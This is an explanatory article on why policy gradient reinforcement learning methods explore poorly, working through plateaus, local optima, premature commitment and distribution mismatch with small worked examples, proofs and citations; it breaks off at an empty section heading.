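# Why policy gradient methods explore poorly: local search, local optima and the limits of random exploration

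## How policy gradient methods learn, and what exploration asks of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Policy gradient methods are one of its main families of algorithms. They improve a *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation, by taking many small steps in the direction that raises the expected reward. Engineers use them to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models.

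Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent that sees only a small part of its environment makes poor decisions because it knows too little, while one that concentrates on unfamiliar parts can miss available reward. Most policy gradient methods have no separate procedure for managing this trade-off. They learn from *on-policy data*, experience that the current policy itself collects, so they get no data about places the policy never visits.

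Policy gradient methods have explored poorly from the start. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the basic algorithm and assumed that randomness in the learner's output would provide enough exploration. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, traced the very large number of samples these methods need on some problems to a "fundamental intertwining" of exploration and exploitation. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, in *PC-PG*, identify poor exploration as the main drawback of direct policy gradient methods and attribute it to the methods being local.

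### A corridor with four rooms

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose an agent starts in the first of four rooms. In each room, it can leave or go on. Leaving gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the attempt. Going on gives no reward in the first three rooms and leads to the next room. In the fourth room, going on gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt.

The rooms are the *states*, leaving and going on are the *actions*, and the payments are the *rewards*. One attempt is an *episode*, and the *horizon* is the maximum number of steps in an episode, here four. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where *t* is the number of steps before the one that earns the reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.9, going on every time gives a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, and leaving at once gives 0.1. In tasks without a natural end, the discount factor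 sets an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps at γ = 0.9.

The value V(s) of a policy π is the expected return from state *s* when π chooses every action. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π from then on. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better *a* is than what π does on average in *s*.

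### The policy gradient theorem

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the theorem on which the family rests. In the notation of Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta V(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\;Q(s,a)$$

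where θ stands for the policy's parameters and *s*₀ for the starting state. The factor d(s) is the *state visitation distribution*: how often the current policy reaches state *s*, with later steps discounted. A state therefore counts only as often as the current policy visits it. Next comes π(a|s), so an action counts only as often as the policy takes it. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change of parameters that makes the action more likely, and Q(s,a) sets how strongly to push in that direction.

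The formula has no term for how a change in policy would change how often the agent visits each state. Sutton and colleagues stress that this is convenient, because the gradient can be estimated by running the policy and averaging over the results. The formula is still the exact derivative, but a derivative describes only tiny changes, and Q(s,a) rates an action on the assumption that the agent follows its current, imperfect policy from the next step on. Kakade and Langford add that the objective barely responds to improvement at states the agent is unlikely to visit, even where the agent needs that improvement to come near the optimum.

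The effect is easiest to see in a *softmax policy* that keeps one number θ(s,a) for each state and action and makes the action's probability proportional to exp θ(s,a). For this policy the gradient is a plain product:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\;\pi(a|s)\;A(s,a)$$

Suppose a cautious policy goes on with probability 0.1 in every room of the corridor. The table gives the exact gradient, without any sampling error. (The factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels against a matching factor in d.)

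| Room | Discounted visits per episode | Advantage of going on | Gradient for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.0093 | −0.00093 |
| 2 | 0.09 | −0.0032 | −0.00003 |
| 3 | 0.0081 | +0.064 | +0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.00073 | +0.81 | +0.00006 |

The advantage of going on in room 4 is 87 times as large as the disadvantage of going on in room 1. But the push on the policy is about sixteen times stronger in room 1, because the agent visits it far more often. That push is towards leaving, since an agent that goes on will most likely leave in room 2 and collect a discounted 0.09 instead of 0.1. Each step towards leaving makes visits to rooms 3 and 4 even rarer. Theorists measure this kind of gap in visits with the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the training distribution.

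Whether the agent solves the corridor depends heavily on its initial policy. If the policy starts with even odds in every room, the advantage of going on is positive in all four, and the agent collects the large reward in one episode out of sixteen on average. Ordinary gradient steps then solve the corridor without special exploration.

The algorithms in common use are variations on the theorem. Williams's REINFORCE replaces Q with the return the agent received, usually minus a baseline such as a running average of recent returns. The *natural policy gradient* rescales the step according to the policy's geometry. For a softmax policy with exact values, Agarwal and colleagues show that it multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage, and the visitation term drops out. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) describes PPO (proximal policy optimisation) as clipping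 its objective to prevent large policy updates. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of attempts from the same starting point and credits each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt and the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is often a grade for the finished answer.

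That last case works because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the method needs derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities but not of the environment or the reward. In the corridor, the natural policy gradient would let the large advantage in room 4 act at full strength if that advantage were estimated accurately. But the cautious policy enters room 4 only once in a thousand episodes, so it collects little data for the estimate.

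### Four failures that look alike

Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of their method converges to a locally optimal policy, in the sense that the gradient tends to zero. A vanishing gradient or a flat learning curve can have quite different causes.

A *plateau* is a region where the gradient is almost zero but the policy is far from optimal. If the 0.1 reward is removed from the corridor, leaving only the final reward of 1, the cautious policy has a value of 0.00007, although 0.729 is attainable. The gradient for going on is about 0.00007 in every room. Because it is positive everywhere, an algorithm with exact gradients and much larger steps could cross the region.

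At a *true local optimum*, no small change improves the policy although a better one exists in the class, so larger steps along the gradient don't help. With the 0.1 reward restored, the policy that always leaves is a local optimum, because going on slightly more often only delays the reward until the agent leaves in the next room. Going on improves the return only if the policy changes a lot in several rooms at once. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) contains a similar case on a grid of three columns and five rows, where the agent moves forward one row at every step and chooses only whether to drift sideways. Always drifting left gains 34.43 and is a critical point, a policy at which the gradient gives no improving direction. Always drifting right brings a small penalty at first but gains 142.47. The left-hand policy never visits most of the states on the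 right-hand path.

*Premature commitment* is a matter of luck, and it occurs even in a *bandit*, a problem with a single state, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a random reward. Researchers score bandit algorithms by *regret*, the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always acting optimally:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action, and μ with the subscript a_t is the average reward of the action taken at time *t*. An agent stuck on an action worth 0.5 when another is worth 0.6 adds 0.1 to its regret at every pull, forever. It gets stuck when the worse action happens to give high rewards early on. The update makes that action more likely, so the agent samples the better one less and stops getting the evidence that would correct the mistake. Williams describes this for a simple REINFORCE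 algorithm with two actions. The algorithm settles on one action with probability 1, and although its expected movement is always towards the better action, the chance of ending on the worse one is never zero. He compares it to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers.

Exact gradients remove this trap. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on a softmax policy, with small enough steps, converges to the optimum if the starting distribution covers every state. This condition always holds in a bandit, which has only one state. Premature commitment therefore comes from sampling, whereas plateaus and local optima are features of the objective.

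Finally, the *data may never contain the reward*. In the corridor without the 0.1 payment, the cautious policy reaches the final payment once in 10,000 episodes, so about nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes miss it. Every return in such a batch is zero, and REINFORCE leaves the policy unchanged. This often happens on a plateau, but a plateau means that the true gradient is close to zero, whereas an empty batch makes the estimate zero. Kakade and Langford observe that a zero estimate can be quite accurate about the gradient's size while giving no information about its direction, which the algorithm needs.

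*Zero Collapse* (2026) describes two ways of reaching this state. In its auction task, a bid below some threshold earns nothing. Under one common way of initializing the network weights, most runs stayed at zero reward from the start because almost all of their initial bids fell below the threshold. Other runs learned for a while and then drifted below it. Centring the initial policy on a rough guess at a sensible bid makes informative samples more likely, but it did not by itself prevent a later collapse.

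### Where the randomness comes from

*Random action noise* is exploration that perturbs the agent's actions without regard to what is still unknown. In its simplest form, *epsilon-greedy*, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Softmax sampling*, also known as Boltzmann exploration, draws each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and a high temperature T makes the choice nearly uniform. For continuous actions such as motor forces, *Gaussian noise* draws the action from a bell curve centered on the preferred one.

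Epsilon-greedy belongs to value-based methods, which learn Q and act on the highest estimate. It takes little computation, needs no stored data and, as Amin and colleagues note, guarantees that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often in the limit. Policy gradient methods instead rely on the randomness of the policy itself to explore. When a value-based method samples actions with a softmax over values, a fixed temperature and bounded rewards keep every action's probability above some floor. A policy gradient method can use the same softmax formula, but its parameters θ can grow without limit, so training can push an action's probability arbitrarily close to zero. Amin and colleagues describe how exploration usually shrinks as training makes the policy greedier.

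Learned randomness also has a benefit. Slides by Kang describe an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a short corridor in which the agent cannot tell the states apart and one state reverses left and right. An epsilon-greedy method with ε = 0.1 can only go mostly right or mostly left, which gives values below −44 and −82 respectively. A policy that learns its own probabilities can go right about 59% of the time, which gives a value of about −11.6.

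Williams worked out how the gradient adjusts the noise in the Gaussian case. When a sampled action does better than the recent average, the standard deviation shrinks if that action lay within one standard deviation of the mean and grows if it lay further out. The search therefore narrows on top of a local hill until it settles there. His simulations showed that if rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, the noise may even vanish before the mean has climbed any hill.

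An obvious response is to keep the noise from shrinking, but that alone can fall short. *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (2026) trained a simulated robot to insert a peg, using five random seeds. With PPO, the robot learned to reach, grasp and lift, and then its return stopped improving. Adding a GRPO-style comparison within groups of actions got the robot past the same plateau after roughly 650 iterations and up to about 95% of the maximum return. That method needed a minimum standard deviation, because without one all the actions in a group become the same and there is nothing to compare. But PPO with the same minimum either stalled or got past the plateau only long after the combined method had converged. On this task, how the update used the noisy samples mattered as much as the noise.

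### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs with exact gradients are the cleanest way to study plateaus and local optima, because they remove sampling error, so any failure that remains comes from local search. They mostly concern environments that are small enough to represent as a table or were built to be hard. Proofs with sampled rewards include the effect of chance and can establish how likely premature commitment is, though often only for bandits. Proofs about random noise and about exploration bonuses (extra reward for visiting states or actions about which little is known) establish how much data an algorithm needs. A lower bound of this sort shows that the method does badly in some environment, but not how common such environments are in practice.

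Experiments only partly fill that gap. In a small controlled experiment, the researcher knows the best policy and can change one factor at a time, so the cause of a failure is usually clear, but how often it happens elsewhere is not. Benchmark studies cover tasks that many groups care about, but tuning, network design and the choice of games or robots all affect how methods rank, and random exploration may score well only because rewards were easy to reach. Measurements on language models cover widely used systems, but the best attainable policy is generally unknown. These models also train on human text for a long time before reinforcement learning, so whether they explore well depends heavily on what they could already do.

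## Proofs with exact gradients: plateaus where reward is out of reach

The cautious policy in the corridor learns badly partly because it collects so little data from the last room. To find out how much of the failure comes from lack of data, theorists study the algorithm with the exact gradient, which in practice would take unlimited experience to compute. Even then, on tasks that give reward only after a long run of correct actions, ordinary gradient ascent barely changes the policy, and the time it needs to learn grows exponentially with the length of the run.

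### Twenty correct choices in a row

Take a task of N binary choices, each with one correct option. An agent that gets all N right earns a reward of 1, and any error ends the episode with 0. There is no discounting. The policy has one parameter per choice, a *logit* θᵢ, which sets the probability of the correct option to pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)). Every logit starts at 0, so every probability starts at 1/2. The value is the product of the probabilities, and its derivatives follow directly:

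$$V=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_i}=V\,(1-p_i)$$

For N = 20 the initial value is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and each derivative is 2⁻²¹. Gradient ascent with step size 1 therefore adds about 0.0000005 to each logit at the first step. The logits stay equal to one another throughout, so a single equation describes the whole course of training. If the steps are treated as continuous time, the number needed to raise every probability from 1/2 to p is

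$$T(p)=\int_{1/2}^{p}\frac{dq}{q^{N+1}(1-q)^2}$$

| Choices N | Value at the start | Gradient of each logit | Steps until the value reaches 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 580 |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,500 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 237,000 |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 150 million |

Each additional choice almost doubles the wait. The learning curve looks flat for nearly the whole run and then rises sharply, because the gradient is proportional to the value itself. With N = 20, the first 108,000 steps only double the value, to two in a million, while going from 1% to 50% takes about 240 steps.

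Much larger steps would cross this plateau. With a step size of 2²¹, the first update would raise every logit by 1 and the second would finish the task, since every component of the gradient points the right way. In the corridor with the 0.1 reward, the same step size would make the cautious agent take the 0.1 in the first room every time instead of going on. Large steps also need exact gradients to work, because a batch without a success gives a gradient estimate of zero, which makes the update zero at any step size.

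The pattern extends beyond this task. The policy gradient is also the average, over episodes, of the return multiplied by the sum of ∇ log π over the actions taken, so episodes without reward contribute nothing to it. Suppose a policy earns a reward in a fraction ε of its episodes, the return never exceeds R, an episode has at most N steps, and the norm of ∇ log π never exceeds G. Then the norm of the gradient is at most εRNG.

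*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves a theorem of this type by assuming that every stochastic policy has at most a small probability of a positive reward. Read literally, that assumption includes the best policies, so it describes tasks where even they rarely earn a reward. The twenty-choice task is more troubling because one policy earns the full reward every time, yet the even-odds policy gets almost no gradient towards it.

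### A chain on which higher derivatives vanish too

Agarwal and colleagues proved a stronger result for a chain of H + 2 states, numbered from 0 to H + 1. The agent starts in state 0, where the only action leads to state 1. In each of the states 1 to H, it has four actions, one that moves it forward a state and three that move it back a state. Once it reaches the last state, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), which gives an effective horizon of H + 1 steps. The policy uses *direct parameterisation*, meaning that its parameters are the action probabilities themselves.

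Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that the forward action has a probability below 1/4 in every state and that all parameters lie strictly between 0 and 1. For every order k up to H/(40 ln 2H) − 1, the k-th derivative of the value then has a norm of at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4}$$

and the value is below the optimum by at least

$$\frac{H+1}{8}-\frac{(H+1)^2}{3^{H}}$$

No initial policy avoids the condition on the forward action in every version of the chain. The least likely of four actions has a probability of at most 1/4, and in some version of the chain that action is the one that leads forward. An agent that moves forward a quarter of the time and back three quarters of the time tends to return to the start, and each extra state divides its chance of reaching the end by about three. At H = 20 such a policy has a value of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, whereas always moving forward has a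 value of about 7.5.

For the proposition to cover even the first derivative, H must be at least 80 ln(2H), which means 562 or more. At that length, the bound on the gradient is about 10⁻⁶⁷ and the guaranteed gap in value is about 70. Shorter chains are flat as well. The large threshold comes from simplifying an earlier inequality in the proof, and that inequality already puts the gradient below 10⁻¹² at H = 100.

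With a fixed step size, gradient ascent takes a long time to cross a region this flat. If the forward probabilities start at 1/8, at least one of them has to change by 1/8 before the policy leaves the region that the proposition describes. At step size 1 and H = 562, this takes more than 10⁶⁶ steps. Rounding is another obstacle, because a parameter equal to 1, stored in the common 32-bit format, does not change when 2⁻²⁵ is added to it. Agarwal and colleagues expect numerical instabilities even for an algorithm that computes its gradients exactly.

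The bounds on higher derivatives matter because optimisation theory has standard methods for escaping *saddle points*, where the gradient is zero but the function rises in some directions and falls in others. These methods use the second derivatives, which measure curvature, to find a rising direction. On the chain, the second derivatives are as small as the first (the proposition covers them from H = 900), and so are further orders as H grows, so the curvature gives no usable direction either. In slides for a talk, Kakade contrasts this with supervised learning, where gradient descent tends to work from any starting point and saddle points cause little trouble, whereas many reinforcement learning problems have "very" flat regions.

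Changing the objective can speed up convergence. In *MADE*, Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) ran gradient ascent with exact gradients on this chain, and the plain method converged very slowly. It converged faster with entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for staying random, and with a related term that penalises small probabilities more severely. It converged fastest with their own term, the sum over all states and actions of the square root of the visitation frequency. The slope of a square root grows without limit near zero, so rarely visited states have the most influence on this term's gradient, whereas they contribute almost nothing to the ordinary gradient. Zhang and colleagues designed the experiment to study optimisation separately from exploration. An agent that had to estimate visitation frequencies from experience would have no estimate for states it had never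 reached.

### When a small gradient does imply a good policy

On the chain, a policy can have a tiny gradient and still be far from optimal. To see what rules this out, one needs a formula for the distance to the optimum. Kakade and Langford supplied it with the *performance difference lemma*, which compares any two policies π and π′:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi'}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^{\pi'}(s,a)$$

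Along an episode that follows π from s₀, the terms γ^(t+1) V^π′(next state) − γ^t V^π′(current state), summed over all steps *t*, cancel in pairs and leave only −V^π′(s₀). The left-hand side is therefore the expected discounted sum of r + γV^π′(next state) − V^π′(current state). Its average for a given state and action is the advantage of that action under π′.

In words, the gain from switching to π is the sum of the old policy's advantages, weighted by how often the *new* policy visits each state. In the corridor with the 0.1 reward, always going on gives discounted visits of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 to the four rooms. Multiplying these by the cautious policy's advantages for going on (−0.0093, −0.0032, +0.064 and +0.81) and adding the results gives 0.63, the difference between the best value of 0.729 and the cautious policy's 0.099. Room 4 contributes 0.59 of this. The policy gradient uses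 the same advantages but weights them by the cautious policy's visits, and in room 4 that weight is a thousand times smaller.

Agarwal and colleagues turn this observation into an inequality. Let π be the current policy, π* an optimal one, and d* the optimal policy's visitation distribution. The lemma gives

$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{*}(s)\sum_a\pi^{*}(a|s)A^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{*}(s)\,\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

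because an average over actions cannot exceed the maximum. Next, multiply and divide each term by d^π(s), the current policy's own visits, and take the largest ratio out of the sum:

$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}\;\le\;\left(\max_s\frac{d^{*}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The sum on the right, after the ratio, measures the gradient. With direct parameterisation, the derivative of the value with respect to π(a|s) is d^π(s)Q(s,a)/(1 − γ). Moving all the probability in every state to its best action, multiplying each change in probability by its derivative, and adding the products gives exactly this sum. It is the largest first-order improvement from any change of policy.

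This is a *gradient domination* property, meaning that a multiple of the gradient's size bounds the distance to the optimum. If the multiple is finite, a policy that has no first-order improvement is optimal. The multiple is the distribution mismatch coefficient from the previous section, here comparing the optimal policy's visits with the current policy's.

In the twenty-choice task, the even-odds policy reaches choice *i* with probability 2^(−(i−1)), and the correct option there has an advantage of 2^(−(21−i)). Their product is 2⁻²⁰ for every choice, so the promised improvement is 20 × 2⁻²⁰. The largest ratio of visits occurs at the last choice, which the best policy always reaches and the even-odds policy reaches once in 524,288 episodes. Multiplying this ratio by the promised improvement gives a bound of 10, while the true gap is just under 1. The inequality would be false without a factor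 of at least 52,000, so the coefficient's enormous size is not just the result of a loose proof. Agarwal and colleagues show that on the chain, the coefficient grows at least in proportion to 4^H for every policy in the flat region.

The objective is not concave, so standard theory does not guarantee that gradient ascent reaches the global maximum. Agarwal and colleagues show the non-concavity on a task equivalent to the two-choice version of the example. A policy with probability 3/4 for both choices has a value of 9/16, and one with probability 1/4 for both has a value of 1/16. The policy halfway between them in logits has a value of 1/4, below their average of 5/16. Gradient domination still holds, however, and they conclude that the non-concavity is not the fundamental difficulty. The main difficulty is poor coverage of the states that matter.

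### Training from many starting states

The ratio d*(s)/d^π(s) changes with the current policy and can become arbitrarily bad during training. A designer who controls where episodes begin can put a ceiling on it. Suppose training episodes start in a state drawn from a distribution μ. The first step of every episode counts towards the visitation distribution with weight 1 − γ, so d^π(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s) whatever the policy does afterwards. The coefficient can therefore never exceed

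$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^{*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

which no longer depends on π. Training from μ does not commit the designer to a task that begins in μ either. Some single policy is optimal from every starting state at once, and the bound covers the value from whatever starting state the designer cares about.

From this Agarwal and colleagues derive a rate for *projected gradient ascent*, which takes a gradient step on the probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. With |S| states, |A| actions and a suitably small step size, the best policy found in T steps is within ε of optimal whenever

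$$T>\frac{64\,\gamma\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\left(\max_s\frac{d^{*}(s)}{\mu(s)}\right)^2$$

If every episode starts in state 0 of the chain, μ is zero everywhere else, so the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call such convergence guarantees vacuous for an agent with one fixed starting state. If μ is uniform over the states, the ratio is at most |S|, and the bound becomes polynomial in the length of the chain.

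Uniform starts remove the exponential growth, but the polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. For H = 20 the ratio under uniform starts is about 7.9, and coming within 1 of the best value of 7.5 takes up to 3 × 10¹³ steps by this formula. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) reports a later analysis that replaces ε² by ε and lowers the power of 1/(1 − γ) from six to five, though the ratio remains squared. These are upper limits for the worst case, and real runs may finish far sooner.

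Suppose each episode of the twenty-choice task begins at one of the twenty choices, picked at random. The agent then faces the last choice in about one episode in ten, and the initial gradient for that choice's logit is 0.025, about 50,000 times larger than before. The agent learns this choice first. Once it nearly always gets the last choice right, a correct second-to-last choice almost always leads to the reward, so the gradient for that choice becomes substantial too. Learning spreads backwards from the reward. If the agent reliably gets every later choice right, the gradient for a choice is at least 1/80 while the agent is still equally likely to get it right or wrong.

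*Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (2025) explains that the algorithm can update the policy in every state at each iteration when the start distribution gives every state positive probability. This resembles soft policy iteration, which improves the policy everywhere at once. Without such a start distribution, the updates can get trapped.

This remedy requires being able to place the agent in any state, which a simulator may allow but a physical robot usually doesn't. In large problems a uniform start distribution helps little, because the coefficient may be as large as the number of states. Agarwal and colleagues point out that keeping it small would require building the start distribution from knowledge of the states that an optimal policy visits, which is close to knowing the solution. Some later algorithms build a broad start distribution during training by storing a policy cover, a set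 of earlier policies that together reach the known parts of the environment.

### What natural policy gradient achieves with exact values

Another remedy keeps the single starting state but changes the update. The natural policy gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly a change in each parameter alters the policy's behaviour in the states it visits. A parameter that matters only in a rarely visited state has a small gradient and an equally small entry in the matrix, so the two cancel when the gradient is multiplied by the inverse.

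In the twenty-choice task, the ordinary gradient for choice *i* is the probability of reaching it, times pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), times the probability of getting all later choices right. The Fisher entry is the product of the first two factors, so dividing by it leaves only the third. For the last choice that factor is 1, so its logit grows by 1 at every step of size 1, however rarely the policy gets that far. The earlier choices follow once the later ones become reliable. In a step-by-step calculation, the value exceeds 1/2 after about 17 steps, while ordinary gradient ascent needs 237,000.

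Agarwal and colleagues proved the general version. For a softmax policy that starts uniform, with exact values and a large enough step size, the natural policy gradient finds an ε-optimal policy within

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}$$

iterations. The bound contains neither the number of states nor the number of actions, and the distribution mismatch coefficient has disappeared as well. On the chain with H = 20 and ε = 1 it comes to 882 iterations. Cen and Chi cite a matching lower bound, which shows that with a constant step size the error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/T in general. Increasing the step size during training, or adding entropy regularisation, makes the error fall geometrically.

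These results assume exact values. With sampled data the algorithm has to estimate them, which brings back the weighting by how often the current policy visits each state. Computing the natural gradient amounts to fitting the advantages by least squares over the states and actions that the current policy produces, so a state with no samples has no influence on the fit. In the twenty-choice task, collecting a hundred samples of the last choice would take about 52 million episodes.

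The theorem that Agarwal and colleagues prove for the sampled version shows where the coverage problem re-enters. Apart from a term that shrinks with more iterations and one for the limits of the policy class, the error contains

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

Here ε_stat is the estimation error of the least-squares fit, and κ measures how poorly the start distribution covers the directions that the optimal policy needs. κ multiplies ε_stat, so it has no effect when the values are exact and ε_stat is zero. Otherwise, ε_stat shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, so an exponentially large κ requires exponentially many samples.

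For policies built on d numerical features of each state and action, some start distribution always keeps κ at or below d, and a designer can compute it from the features alone, without knowing the optimal policy. This improves on the mismatch coefficient, but the agent must still be able to start in the states and actions that the distribution selects. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that when it cannot, every method they study suffers to some degree from insufficient exploration once samples are finite.

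### Other algorithms solve the same chain quickly

Algorithms designed for exploration solve the chain with a polynomial number of samples, so the result is a fair criticism of policy gradients. Agarwal and colleagues say that it applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient and is not an information-theoretic limit, that is, a limit on what any algorithm could learn from the available data.

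One of these is R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) presented as a simpler and more general alternative to Kearns and Singh's earlier E³. The agent keeps a complete model of its environment, in which every action in every state initially gives the highest possible reward. It always follows the best plan under this model and corrects the model as it observes what actions do. Untried actions look like the best options, so the agent plans to reach them. After it has tried an action, the model no longer overstates that action's reward, and the agent moves on to other untried actions.

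On the chain, this amounts to a methodical search. One trial of each action in each state is enough in principle, because every action has a fixed outcome. Even if the agent tries the three backward actions in each state before the forward one, it takes only about seven steps per state, since each backward action uses one step back and one to return. At H = 562, it reaches the reward in fewer than 4,000 steps. Gradient ascent would need more than 10⁶⁶ updates to leave the plateau on the same chain, each with an exact gradient that no finite sample provides.

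An agent that remembers which option ended each failed episode, and takes the other one next time, solves the twenty-choice task even faster. It makes at most twenty errors and succeeds by the twenty-first episode, whereas random choices succeed in about one episode in a million. This agent learns from each failure which option to avoid. REINFORCE learns nothing from the same episodes because it multiplies each update by the return, which is zero.

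This comparison favours R-MAX in one respect, because a chain is small enough for R-MAX to store an entry for every state and action and learn about each one separately. This is not feasible for camera images or text, where an agent may never see the same state twice. Policy gradients remain attractive there because a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

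## Proofs with exact gradients: local optima and slow recovery

The tasks in the previous section are hard because the agent almost never reaches the reward. Gradient ascent can also stall when good rewards are easy to reach and the agent visits every state often. Sometimes a much better policy exists, but every small change towards it lowers the expected return. In other cases the gradient eventually leads to the best policy, but first makes the best action so unlikely that recovery takes an enormous number of steps. The proofs below again assume exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause these failures.

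### Two states and one shared parameter

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, devised a very small example of the first kind, and DeWeese and Qu work through it in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*. An agent is in a left state or a right state. From either state, the left action takes it to the left state and the right action takes it to the right state. The agent tries to keep its costs low. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right costs nothing. The discount factor is 0.8, and an episode starts on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4. The policy has one parameter θ, the probability of taking the right action, which is the same in both states.

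An agent that always goes left pays 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total from the left state and 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 from the right state, which averages to 5.4. An agent that always goes right pays 2 from the left state and nothing from the right state, or 1.2 on average. For policies in between, the next state is the right one with probability θ whatever the current state, and the expected cost works out to

$$J(\theta)=5.4+7.8\,\theta-12\,\theta^2$$

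At θ = 0 the slope of the cost is +7.8, so going right slightly more often raises the cost. Gradient descent therefore stays at the always-left policy, although the always-right policy has less than a quarter of the cost. The cost rises to 6.67 at θ = 0.325 and does not fall back to 5.4 until θ = 0.65. With small steps, any run that starts below 0.325 ends at always-left, and any run that starts above it ends at the best policy.

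The 7.8 follows from the policy gradient theorem. Under the always-left policy, the discounted visits are 4.6 for the left state and 0.4 for the right state. One right move from the left state, followed by left moves forever, costs 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, which is 1.8 more than staying. One right move from the right state saves 1.2 by postponing the costly move back to the left state. Weighting these changes in cost by the discounted visits gives 4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 7.8.

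Going right from the left state lowers the cost only if the agent then stays on the right for a while. Two right moves followed by left moves give a cost of 5.84, three give 5.07, and four give 4.46, the first below 5. The gradient at θ = 0 gives these longer excursions no weight, because an episode with *m* right moves has a probability of order θ^*m* when θ is tiny, and the first derivative keeps only the *m* = 1 term. In the formula for J, the benefit of repeated right moves is in the −12θ² term, which has zero slope at θ = 0.

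Giving each state its own parameter removes this trap, because the gradient for the right state's parameter then depends only on that state's advantage, which favours staying there. Once the agent stays on the right with probability above 0.75, crossing from the left state costs less than 5, and the left state's parameter shifts toward crossing too. With a single parameter, the left state's larger contribution to the gradient outweighs the right state's.

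Bhandari and Russo prove more generally that the objective has no suboptimal stationary points if the start distribution is exploratory, the policy class is closed under policy improvement, and the one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points. "Closed" means that improving any policy in the class, by switching every state to its currently best action, gives a policy in the class. The example's class is not closed, because this improvement on always-left is to stay in whichever state the episode starts, at a cost of 3, and one shared θ cannot express that.

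The condition on the start distribution matters too. If every episode began on the left, the always-left policy would never visit the right state, and the gradient for that state's parameter would be zero. A similar problem occurs on DeWeese and Qu's grid, where always drifting left is a critical point even though the agent knows exactly where it is.

Starting episodes from a wide range of states does not by itself rule out poor critical points either. In another of their examples, two cooperating agents each hold a number, 0 or 1, and each sees only its own. The pair earns 10 per step when both choose 1 and 3 when both choose 0, and loses 5 each time an agent switches its number. Episodes start from all four combinations. Both agents always choosing 0 is a critical point that earns 24.2, while both always choosing 1 earns 95.8. Under the worse policy, the agents spend only 2.1% of their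 discounted time with both holding 1, the state in which keeping the number would be rewarded immediately.

### Testing a change for several steps at a time

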